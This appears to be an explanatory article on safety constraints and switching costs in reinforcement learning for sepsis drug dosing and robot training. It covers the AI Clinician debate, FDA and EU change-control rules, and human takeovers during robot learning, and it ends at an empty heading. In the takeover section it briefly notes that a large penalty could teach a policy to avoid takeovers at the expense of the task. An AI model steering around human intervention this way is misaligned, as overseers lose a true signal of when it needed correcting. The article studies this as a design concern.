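# Safety constraints and switching costs in medical and robotic reinforcement learning

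## What reinforcement learning is, and two kinds of switching cost

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a decision rule through trial and error. A computer program acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its rule so that later scores tend to be higher. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, places these methods among the tools for sequential decision making, where each choice changes the situation in which the next one is made. Examples include treating a patient over several days, steering a car, and moving a robot arm.

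A program can lose a million games against itself while learning chess without harming anyone. Trials on patients or machines can do harm, so engineers limit what the program may try. Researchers use "switching cost" for two largely unrelated problems with changing course. A jump in dose can upset a patient's circulation, and a hospital needs fresh approval to install a new version of the decision rule.

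### An infusion as a decision problem

Norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels, is a convenient example. Doctors infuse it continuously in septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure that follows severe infection. It is their first-choice drug, as *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime, 2026) explains. International guidelines from 2026 recommend a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) of at least 65 mmHg. Trials usually start the drug at 0.05 to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, the unit used for every dose below.

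Suppose a program sets the dose once every four hours for three days. Four-hour steps keep the arithmetic small, but adjustments in real intensive care are more frequent. *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* describes staff adjusting the infusion as often as the patient needs.

The usual mathematical form for such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) writes a fixed-length MDP as $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, H, d_1)$. In bedside care, the symbols mean the following.

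- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, the situations that the program can tell apart. Take four bands of pressure (below 55, 55 to 64, 65 to 74, 75 and above) and five doses that may be running now (0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4). That makes 20 states. The running dose belongs in the state because an increase does less for a patient who already receives a lot: Hiroto and colleagues cite evidence that the response of blood pressure is much weaker from 0.3 upward.
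- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, here the same five doses, one of which the program picks for the next four hours. They span the common range that *Pharmacologic Strategies for Intraoperative Hypotension When Ephedrine Is Unavailable* gives.
- $P$ holds the transition probabilities, the chance of each next state given the present state and action. The program does not know them in advance.
- $r$ is the reward, the score for each step. Let it be 1 if the step ends with the pressure at 65 or above, and 0 otherwise.
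- $H$ is the horizon, the number of decisions. Three days of four-hour steps make 18.
- $d_1$ describes the mix of conditions in which patients arrive.

The transitions are uncertain. In *Effect on capillary refill time of volume expansion*, doctors raised the dose in 36 patients, typically from 0.23 to 0.42. Pressure rose by at least 15% in 28 patients and by less in the other eight.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action contain everything relevant to what comes next. Pressure and dose alone clearly don't contain all of that, so a common fix is to add more readings to the state, including older ones. *A Benchmark for Low-Switching-Cost Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulator of sepsis treatment that reports 46 clinical features, and combines four consecutive sets of readings into a state of 184 numbers.

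The reward is also a design choice, and this one is crude because it rewards blood pressure and ignores the drug's other effects. In a study of 250 patients with septic shock by Hiroto and colleagues, 34% developed heart rhythm disturbances, and the risk rose with both the highest dose and the length of the infusion. The sickest patients also tend to receive high doses, so the drug may not account for all of the increase. The simulator in Xu and colleagues instead gives +15 if the patient recovers and −15 if the patient dies, which captures what matters but leaves the program without feedback until the end. A third option is to record harm as a separate safety cost and cap it, which turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) reviews this framework.

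### From outcomes to a policy

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that maps a state to an action. For the infusion, it is a table of 360 doses, one for each of 20 states at each of 18 steps. Running the policy on one patient produces a trajectory, the record of states, doses and rewards over the three days.

Policies differ in how well they do over the long run, and the value function measures this:

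$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t \;\Big|\; s_h = s\Big]$$

For the infusion, this is the average number of remaining steps that end on target for a patient who is in state $s$ at step $h$ and whose doses follow $\pi$ from then on. With no fixed end, the sum could grow forever, so a discount factor gives later rewards less weight. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same average if the program gives dose $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

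Suppose a patient is at 58 mmHg on a dose of 0.2. A 15% rise would bring the pressure above 65, so 28 in 36, or 78%, can serve as a rough estimate of the chance that doubling the dose succeeds. Suppose also that holding the dose succeeds 30% of the time, and that a patient can expect 10 further steps on target after a success and 6 after a failure. Then doubling the dose is worth $0.78 \times (1+10) + 0.22 \times 6 = 9.9$ and holding it is worth $0.30 \times 11 + 0.70 \times 6 = 7.5$. A policy that always picks the action with the highest $Q$ would double the dose.

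The program has to estimate these numbers from experience. Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest methods, corrects one estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big(r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$ is a small learning rate. The term in brackets is the step's reward plus the best estimate from $s'$, minus the old estimate.

Estimates improve only for actions that somebody tries. A program that always gives the dose with the highest current estimate may miss a better one. The program therefore has to explore, sometimes taking an action whose result it cannot yet predict well. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes the highest-estimated action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random one with probability $\varepsilon$.

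Regret measures what all this costs. Bai, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost*, define it over $K$ trajectories as

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( V_1^{*}(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \big)$$

where $V^{*}$ is the value of the best possible policy, $\pi_k$ is the policy in use for patient $k$, and $s_1^k$ is that patient's starting state. If the best policy keeps patients on target for 15 steps out of 18, and the program manages 11 for its first 20 patients and 14 for the next 80, the regret is $20 \times 4 + 80 \times 1 = 160$ steps. That is 640 patient-hours below target which the best policy would have avoided.

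Methods also differ in which data they can learn from. An on-policy method learns only from actions that its current policy chose, so each time it changes the policy, it must use the new one to collect more data. An off-policy method, such as Q-learning, can also learn from actions that an earlier policy or a human doctor chose. Offline learning uses only a fixed set of records, such as last year's infusion charts, with no new treatment. Yin and colleagues think that most real problems are offline, because real-world experiments are so often unsafe, illegal or costly. But if no doctor ever gave 0.4 to a patient with a pressure of 70, the charts cannot show what would have happened.

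### Two prices under one name

The action switching cost is the price of changing the action between consecutive steps. Over one trajectory it comes to

$$C_{\text{action}} = \sum_{t=2}^{H} c(a_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad c(a,a) = 0$$

The switching cost $c$ may be the same for every change, or it may grow with the size of the change, as in $\kappa\,|a_t - a_{t-1}|$. Size plausibly matters for norepinephrine, since an abrupt rise in blood pressure can trigger a reflex that slows the heart. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) uses a constant switching cost, so the program repeats its last action until the accumulated gain from changing exceeds $c$. If the gain from a new dose were 0.3 per step and $c$ were 1, the program would keep the old dose for three steps and switch at the fourth.

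The policy switching cost is the number of times the deployed policy changes, the deployed policy being the one that acts on real patients:

$$C_{\text{policy}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \mathbf{1}\{\pi_k \neq \pi_{k+1}\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two policies differ anywhere and 0 otherwise. Bai and colleagues compare policies from one trajectory to the next. Xu and colleagues compare them at every step, so replacing the policy in the middle of a patient's treatment also counts.

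Neither cost determines the other. Suppose a patient receives 18 doses under a single policy that prescribes 0.2 when the pressure is below 65 and 0.1 otherwise. If 0.2 always raises this patient's pressure above 65 and 0.1 always lets it fall back below, the dose changes all 17 times it can. If each change costs $\kappa$ times its size, the action switching cost is $17 \times 0.1\,\kappa = 1.7\,\kappa$, while the policy switching cost is zero because the policy never changes.

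Now suppose the hospital installs a new policy at the start of the second day and another at the start of the third. The three policies differ in only one state, a pressure of 55 to 64 mmHg and a current dose of 0.1, for which they prescribe 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. This patient's pressure stays at 72 mmHg, where all three prescribe 0.1. The action switching cost is zero because the dose never changes, but the policy switching cost is 2.

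That second case also shows that the policy count is coarse, because rewriting one state counts as much as rewriting the whole table. Bai and colleagues therefore work mainly with a finer version, the local switching cost, which counts every pair of step and state at which the prescription changed. Each replacement above altered one state at 18 steps, so the local cost is 36. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* that the local cost is never below the plain count and never above $|\mathcal{S}|H$ times it. The local cost is closer to the workload of a committee that reviews only the altered entries, but a committee that repeats its full review every time might as well use the plain count.

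The two costs also need different remedies. A designer can subtract the action switching cost from the reward, because the state includes the current dose, and a policy can then learn to avoid needless changes. The policy switching cost arises from the sequence of policies that the learning algorithm deploys on the ward, not from any single policy, so only the algorithm's schedule for deploying new policies can reduce it, not a penalty in the reward.

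Papers do not always distinguish the two kinds of switching cost. *Near-Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Switching Costs* (2023) defines switching costs as the costs of changing policies, but its medical example is the human effort and tests that each change of treatment requires. A reader could easily take that to mean a change of drug or dose in one patient. Bai and colleagues give a clearer medical example, in which doctors can run only a fixed policy that experts have approved, and every new policy needs separate approval. For robots, Xu and colleagues give a more physical reason to limit switching, because changing the policy during an operation may be risky or inconvenient.

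### Why standard algorithms run into trouble

"Safe" can describe the final policy or the process that produced it. Kushwaha and colleagues' definition covers both, requiring the safety constraints to hold during training and deployment. A program can easily be safe in one sense but not the other. One program might give dangerous doses to its first two hundred patients, then settle on a policy that never does so again. Another might learn entirely from old charts, harming nobody in the process, but end with a policy that prescribes something reckless in a state the charts hardly cover. Regret is not a reliable measure of safety, because it adds up lost reward across patients, and the total can be good even when one patient suffers a catastrophe.

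Standard algorithms were developed in games and simulators, where bad trials do little harm and policies are easy to replace. Exploration is the first difficulty. Under ε-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and five doses, each dose has a 2% chance per step of being chosen at random, so over 18 steps about 30% of patients would receive the top dose of 0.4 at least once for no medical reason. Random choices also raise the action switching cost, because the dose jumps away and usually jumps back four hours later. Murphy calls this "dithering" and mentions a variant that repeats each random action for several steps. That would reduce the jumps, but it would also keep patients on a bad dose for longer.

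The other difficulty is how often the policy changes. Basic Q-learning has no separate deployment step, because the policy follows the current estimates and these are updated after every step. Suppose that in some state a dose of 0.1 has an estimate of 8.0 and a dose of 0.2 has 7.9. A patient receives 0.1, and four hours later the pressure is below target, which gives a reward of 0, and the best estimate from the new state is 6.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first estimate drops to $8.0 + 0.1 \times (0 + 6.0 - 8.0) = 7.8$, so the policy now prescribes 0.2 in the original state. A hundred patients would bring 1,800 such updates. Not all of them would change the preferred dose, but if a tenth did and each change took a committee a week to approve, the approvals would take more than three years.

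Much of this is avoidable, because learning and acting can use separate policies. Xu and colleagues use a deployed policy to choose actions, while an off-policy method updates a training policy in the background. The training policy replaces the deployed one only when some criterion is met. Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, proved that for small tabular problems the number of replacements can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. But fewer replacements do not make the trials safer, because a deployed policy that explores at random keeps giving random doses until it is replaced.

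## Where limits on treatment policies come from

Medicine and law limit which doses a program may try and how often a hospital can replace its treatment policy, and any algorithm must work within those limits.

### Irreversible harm and safe ranges

In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues trained a policy that chose a sepsis treatment every hour. They point out that a mistake in a stable patient can easily be reversed an hour later, whereas a wrong action in a critical patient may have permanent consequences. Critical patients are common in sepsis treatment. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of people with septic shock die in hospital. A program learning how to set the norepinephrine infusion could perhaps compare rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in a patient with a blood pressure of 72 mmHg,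 but the same comparison might kill a patient at 50 mmHg.

Leaving the treatment unchanged is not always a safe fallback. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) notes that taking patients off a ventilator too early and leaving them on it too long are both associated with higher mortality.

Other limits are ranges for things that staff already measure. The figures below come from three sources. The first is the entry criteria of a septic shock trial, *Protocolized reduction of non resuscitation fluids versus usual care* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva). The second is a trial of insulin dosing, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The third is *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025), in which Yan, Shen and colleagues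 trained sepsis policies under explicit safety limits.

| Measurement | Figure | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | 65 mmHg or above | Level that drugs should maintain in septic shock | ClinicalTrials.Veeva |
| Blood lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen | Above 2 mmol/L | Part of the definition of septic shock | ClinicalTrials.Veeva |
| Blood glucose | 70 to 180 mg/dL | Target range | Ying and colleagues |
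| Blood glucose | Below 54 mg/dL | Clinically significant low | Ying and colleagues |
| Blood glucose | Below 40 mg/dL | Severe low | Ying and colleagues |
| Oxygen saturation | At least 92% | Safety limit in training | Yan and colleagues |
| Urine output | At least 0.5 mL per kg per hour | Safety limit in training | Yan and colleagues |

Not all of these thresholds can serve as limits in the same way. Patients with septic shock arrive with lactate above 2, so no policy could keep it below 2 from the first step. A designer would have to limit something else, such as how long lactate stays high.

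Yan and colleagues kept oxygen and urine separate from the reward, which they based on a standard score of organ failure. Because the score combines several organs, a policy can raise its total reward while passing through a dangerous state.

The pressure target is more contentious. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes growing evidence that a single target does not suit every patient with sepsis. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) cites trials in which different pressure targets made no difference to mortality, and others in which improving a short-term measure worsened survival. A strict limit at 65 mmHg might therefore rule out the best policy for some patients. I think the case for a hard floor on glucose is much stronger than the case for a hard pressure floor at exactly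 65 mmHg.

### Gaps between measurements and differences between patients

A limit on lactate works only if someone takes a blood sample. In *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) divided intensive care records into one-hour steps and found 39% of the values missing across the 53 features they kept. Some were missing because doctors had not ordered the test, so a missing value can indicate how ill the patient looked. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) describes irregular timing as one of the defining features of treatment.

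A common way to fill gaps between measurements is to carry the last value forward, as Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) did in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. Suppose a patient's lactate is 1.8 at 8 a.m. and 4 at the next sample, at 2 p.m. The filled-in record shows lactate within the limit for those six hours, although the patient may have crossed it at 9 a.m. Longer time steps leave fewer gaps, but a policy that acts every four hours responds more slowly to a sudden fall in blood pressure.

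Patients with the same readings can respond differently to the same dose, and hospitals treat them differently. Kalimouttou and colleagues studied when doctors add vasopressin to norepinephrine, another drug that narrows blood vessels. Doctors in one Pennsylvania hospital system typically waited until the norepinephrine dose reached 0.6, while those in a Californian system started at 0.14. Charts from the Californian system alone would contain few examples of doctors waiting until 0.6.

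A policy that works well on average can still work badly for some patients. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, compared an AI system's recommendations with doctors' decisions for 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. Suppose one case in ten is complex, and a policy harms 2% of simple cases and 12% of complex ones. The policy would meet a 4% limit because it harms 3% of patients overall, even though it harms the patients who most need protection at three times the limit.

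### The burden of changing a regimen

Each new dose takes staff time. In the trial by Ying and colleagues, doctors reviewed 760 insulin recommendations for 75 patients over five days, or about two per patient per day. If a system revised doses every hour, staff would have to review far more recommendations or let the doses change without review.

Large jumps in dose are hard on patients, and limits on physiology do not prevent them. Yan and colleagues measured how much the vasopressor dose changed over time. Doctors scored 4.34, a policy without safety limits scored 48.1, and a policy trained under oxygen and urine limits scored 50.5.

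### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from hospital records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* in 2018. They developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions at one US teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The records held 48 variables in four-hour steps for up to 72 hours per patient, and the team grouped these measurements into 750 states. Five levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not.

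The team built 500 models and kept the one with the best pessimistic estimate of its value. On the test hospitals, they estimated the policy's value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Under it, patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations.

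That last result is weaker than it sounds. Vasopressor doses matched 58% of the time, but patients received a vasopressor only 17% of the time. The doctor and the program must therefore have both chosen no vasopressor at least 41% of the time. Patients who need none are usually less ill, so more of them would probably survive whether or not the program's advice was good.

The estimated values raise a similar problem. The team used weighted importance sampling, which gives most weight to patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have. Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found that a policy of giving no drugs at all usually scored higher than the doctors. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues explained that the method evaluates such a policy only on patients who received no drugs, who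 are the healthiest. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They also noted that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients.

The reply rebuts the claim that the AI Clinician is effectively a no-drug policy, but it does not show that the estimate of the policy's performance is reliable. If an evaluation method can rank withholding all drugs above ordinary care, a high score from it is poor evidence that a policy is safe.

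The reply described other safeguards. The team had excluded actions that doctors rarely took, and in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action. There was less evidence for the recommendations in the other 237 states. The team also simulated patients under the doctors' own policy and got a mortality rate of 22.47%, almost identical to the real rate of 22.5%. This match supports the model of ordinary care, but not its predictions for doses that doctors seldom gave.

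Critics also objected to the four-hour steps, which the team conceded were coarse, and to a reward based on survival alone. The team defended survival as the outcome that matters to patients. But Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that such rewards ignore families' decisions to stop treatment. If doctors withdraw vasopressors from a dying patient, a program may learn that withdrawing them caused the death. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) now warn that labeling every death in the data as a failure biases models toward more aggressive treatment.

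A later trial compared early vasopressors and restricted fluid, a simple version of the AI Clinician's general advice, with more fluid and later vasopressors. Mortality at 90 days did not differ between the two groups, according to doctors' comments on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal. Tailoring treatment to each patient could still help, but giving everyone more vasopressor and less fluid does not appear to save lives.

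### What doctors have tested since

In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues said their system was nowhere near ready to direct treatment. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes the next step, which was to run the system in "shadow mode", where the doctors on duty do not see its advice. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* then describes a plan to run it at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, to prepare for a large randomised trial. Imperial scheduled the study for February to June 2023, and a registry copy last updated that February lists its status as unknown.

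Much of the newer evidence still comes from records of past treatment. Kalimouttou and colleagues used data from 14,453 patients to learn and test a rule for starting vasopressin. In the external test data, the rule would have started the drug in 87% of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. The odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the rule. The team adjusted for many differences between patients, but not for those missing from the records. In the CHEST Physician article *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than doctors.

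Research on insulin dosing has gone as far as a randomized trial. Ying and colleagues assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to doses from an AI system or from senior physicians. Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.6% in the physician group, which was enough to show that the system was not meaningfully worse. No patient in either group had severe low blood sugar. Doctors confirmed every dose and accepted 98.9% of the recommendations, so the trial supports AI advice under daily review but doesn't show how the system would perform alone.

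Having physicians review treatment recommendations may be worthwhile even when the recommendations are often poor. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians six complex sepsis decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed the recommendations every time. However, these were written cases, without the time pressure of a real ward.

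### Why a new version takes so long

The insulin trial also shows how slowly evidence about a single version accumulates. Each patient took part for only five days, but the team began screening in October 2021, finished in September 2022, completed the analysis in March 2024 and published in May 2025. Ethics committees at all three hospitals had to approve the study first. If the team had replaced the algorithm halfway through, the result would have described a mixture of two systems, with too few patients to evaluate either.

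In the United States, a manufacturer also generally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A learning algorithm might produce such a change every week. The review does not always involve a trial. *Transforming sepsis management* cites evaluations in which fewer than 10% of FDA-approved AI devices had support from prospective trials.

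### Agreeing changes in advance

Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes for the FDA to authorise along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the planned modifications, assess their benefits and risks, and include a protocol for the data, retraining, performance tests and release of each update. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new submission.

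For the norepinephrine program, a plan might allow retraining every three months on new charts, with the same five doses and the same kind of patient. It might also require each candidate policy to pass a fixed set of safety tests before release. Adding vasopressin as a second drug would fall outside the plan and probably need a new review. Policy changes within the plan are much cheaper than changes outside it, but the manufacturer still pays for the tests each time.

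The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. Medical devices must also satisfy the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. For higher-risk devices, the independent body that certified the device must approve changes that could affect its safety or performance. A plan that satisfies the AI Act does not by itself remove the need for this approval.

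### A trial in which the policy kept learning

In Oralytics, a US dental-health trial that ran from 2023 to 2024, a policy learned from participants on a fixed schedule. Twice a day, the program decided whether to send each participant a phone message encouraging them to brush. A sensor in the toothbrush measured how well they brushed, and the reward included a penalty for messages likely to become a nuisance. The trial enrolled 79 participants for 70 days each.

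The program updated its policy once a week, using data from all participants, so a participant would encounter about ten versions over ten weeks. Updating after every decision could have produced 140. The researchers fixed the learning procedure before the trial, so nobody had to approve each new version.

The researchers also kept the probability of sending a message between 20% and 80%. Over 140 decisions, each person would therefore get between 28 and 112 messages on average, whatever the program learned. These bounds kept the decisions random enough to estimate the messages' effects afterwards. If the phone could not fetch new decisions, it used a schedule already stored in the app.

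The trial showed that weekly learning could work within a clinical protocol, but it had no comparison group without the learning program, so it could not show how much the learning improved brushing. The researchers planned a randomised trial to measure this. The low stakes also made the design possible, because an unwanted message is only a small nuisance. A similar rule for norepinephrine could force the program to give a patient with a blood pressure of 50 mmHg the wrong dose one time in five.

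## Where limits on robots and self-driving vehicles come from

A robot arm can drop a peg two hundred times without harming anyone, so the limits on what it may try come mostly from its hardware, the things it might hit, and the need for someone to reset the setup afterwards. Self-driving vehicles share those limits, but they also carry passengers and drive among strangers, so regulators are also concerned with their software.

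### What a bad trial breaks

Each joint of a robot arm can turn only until it hits a mechanical stop, and hitting the stop at speed sends a shock through the gears. Torque, the twisting force at the joint, is also limited. Holding a 5 kg object 0.8 metres from the shoulder takes about 39 newton-metres, before counting the arm's own weight. The heat in an electric motor grows roughly with the square of its torque, so a policy that doubles the torque produces about four times the heat, which the motor may withstand for a few seconds but not for an hour.

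Speed limits exist mainly because of collisions, since doubling an arm's speed quadruples its kinetic energy. Walking robots also fall, especially early in learning. A 50 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.7 metres releases as much energy as a 7 kg weight falling five metres. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even one violation can cause serious problems in tasks such as collision avoidance, so a limit that holds only on average may not be enough.

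Wear is less visible. Gears have a little slack, so their teeth knock together whenever they reverse direction. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) trained an arm that takes seven commands per second. If a policy reversed direction at every command, the teeth would knock together 25,200 times an hour. Random exploration tends to produce this kind of motion unless something smooths the commands, and a reward for finishing the task doesn't discourage it.

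A policy can also appear to succeed while damaging the workpiece. In one of the team's tasks, a robot arm had to fit a lid into an opening, one edge first and then the other. A rival method, HIL-SERL, sometimes pushed the lid through the opening instead, which could damage the parts. It scored 84% when the team did not count those trials as successes, and would have scored 100% if they had.

Carrying passengers adds limits on acceleration and on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If a bus builds up to a braking rate of 2 m/s² over one second, the jerk is 2 m/s³ and most standing passengers can adjust. If it reaches the same braking rate in a tenth of a second, the jerk is 20 m/s³ and people may fall over. But in an emergency, a vehicle has to brake harder than is comfortable. At 15 metres per second, a car needs 56 metres to stop at 2 m/s² and only 14 metres at 8 m/s². If a child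 steps out 30 metres ahead, a car limited to 2 m/s² will hit the child at about 10 metres per second. A designer should therefore make avoiding collisions a hard constraint and let the policy sacrifice comfort to meet it.

Finally, resetting a robot's workspace between trials takes human labour. Iavorskaia and colleagues tested each policy from 50 starting positions at intervals during training. If a person needed 20 seconds to put the parts back after each trial, the resets for one round of tests would take about 17 minutes, nearly as long as the 20 minutes of training the team allowed for the easiest task.

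### How much real practice a robot needs

Iavorskaia and colleagues used a UR5, a common industrial robot arm. They first trained a neural network to imitate 20 human demonstrations. They then froze that network and trained a second policy to add corrections to its commands, while a person watched and took over when necessary. Training lasted 20 minutes on the easiest task and 45 minutes on each of the other four. They repeated everything three times, so this method alone took about ten hours of training.

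The table gives final success rates in percent. HIL-SERL (Luo et al., 2025) also uses human takeovers, but it learns the whole policy instead of corrections to a frozen one.

| Method | Peg, easy | Peg, hard | Lid | Cable, two cameras | Cable, three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 20 demonstrations | 36 | 28 | 44 | 46 | 70 |
| Imitation, 100 demonstrations | 84 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 92 |
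| HIL-SERL | 100 | 94 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Res-HIL | 100 | 96 | 100 | 88 | 100 |

Without human help, a method that learned corrections by trial and error never succeeded more than 4% of the time on any task, even though it started from 100 demonstrations. The comparison covers one robot arm and tasks that take a few seconds each, so it is weak evidence about walking robots or long jobs. The published tables report success, speed and training time but not breakages, so they don't show how well the human takeovers protected the equipment.

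Several newer systems try to reduce how much humans have to do. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software intervenes automatically, guided by a single demonstration. On five of six tasks, this method reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL did with a human. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports that humans intervened in a 57% smaller share of the robot's steps than with HIL-SERL on five real tasks.

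Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), reports an average success rate of 89.67% on five real tasks. Its human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL. If those rates are again shares of the robot's steps, an hour of training would need about 28 seconds of human control instead of 32 minutes. The robot still gets plenty of help, but most of it now comes from software. Someone also still has to watch the robot. In one kind of failure, the arm lost the object but continued its transport motion, and the attempt failed unless a human took over. The intervention rate doesn't include the time spent watching for such cases.

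### Takeovers as a safeguard and a training signal

The operators in *Res-HIL* took over when a motion was likely to cause failure, damage or a situation from which the robot could not recover. They returned control once the robot could continue safely. Each takeover gave the algorithm an example of a better action and marked when the policy's own actions had become unacceptable.

The example works as follows. The robot executes the sum of two commands,

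$$a_t = a_t^{\text{base}} + a_t^{\text{res}}$$

where the first comes from the frozen network and the second is the learned correction. When a human commands $a_t^{\text{human}}$ instead, the algorithm trains the correction towards $a_t^{\text{human}} - a_t^{\text{base}}$. If the frozen network would have moved the gripper 4 mm to the left and the human moved it 1 mm to the right, the target correction is 5 mm to the right.

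The timing matters because a takeover can hide a failure. Suppose the arm is about to crush a peg, the operator rescues it, and the peg goes in. The trial ends in success, and the reward gives no sign that the policy nearly broke something. Iavorskaia and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the last three actions before a takeover:

$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - 0.05 \times 0.6^{\,i}, \qquad i = 0, 1, 2$$

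The last action before a takeover is penalized by 0.05, the one before it by 0.03, and the one before that by 0.018. Only the first two takeovers in a trial count, so the total penalty never exceeds 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success. Larger penalties could teach the policy to avoid takeovers at the expense of the task.

The penalty and training on the human's actions both helped. On the easy peg task, the full method reached 100% in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed constant help. Without training on the human's actions, it reached 20%.

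But three actions at seven per second cover less than half a second, so if an operator takes a full second to react, the original mistake falls outside the window and is not penalized. The penalty also reflects what worried the operator, which may differ from what would have caused harm, so it is a poor substitute for a separately measured safety cost.

Corrections from human experts are also less reliable than one might expect. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. They also tended to step in when the robot stalled, which is useful for speeding up learning, but a robot can also do damage while it is making progress. People might watch for danger more closely if the robot were real and expensive.

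A cautious operator takes over early, which protects the robot but prevents the policy from learning what its own actions would have done. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of takeovers had a significant effect on learning, and suggests a procedure in which operators complete the first three to five attempts themselves and later let the robot explore within safety boundaries until time runs out. After five failures in a row, they demonstrate the whole task again. Operators can't follow this procedure strictly while the robot is moving, so it is at best a guide.

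All of this assumes that a person can react in time. That is reasonable for a slow arm on a bench, but a falling robot reaches the floor in well under a second, so fast systems also need an automatic safety filter.

### Why replacing a policy mid-motion is risky

Xu and colleagues warned about changing a robot's policy during an operation. In the cable task, for example, the old policy might take the cable around the left side of a post and the new one around the right. Either would succeed alone, but if the new policy takes over halfway, the arm may drag the cable back against the post, because the new policy has little or no experience of starting from that position.

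The command can also jump when one policy replaces another. Say the old policy is turning a joint at 0.5 radians per second and the new one commands −0.3. At seven commands per second, the joint has about 0.14 seconds to make the change, which requires an acceleration of 5.6 radians per second squared. This can happen even if each policy moves smoothly on its own. The two switching costs then occur together, because replacing the policy also causes an abrupt change of action. If the new policy relies on a memory of recent observations, it may also start with that memory empty.

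The simplest remedy is to wait until the current task ends before switching. Xu and colleagues found that considering a replacement only at the start of a new trial reduced the number of switches and worked more reliably across different tasks. The switch can also wait until a car is parked, but engineers have to design a safe handover for a robot that has to keep balancing or a pump that never stops.

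### What a new driving policy costs a fleet

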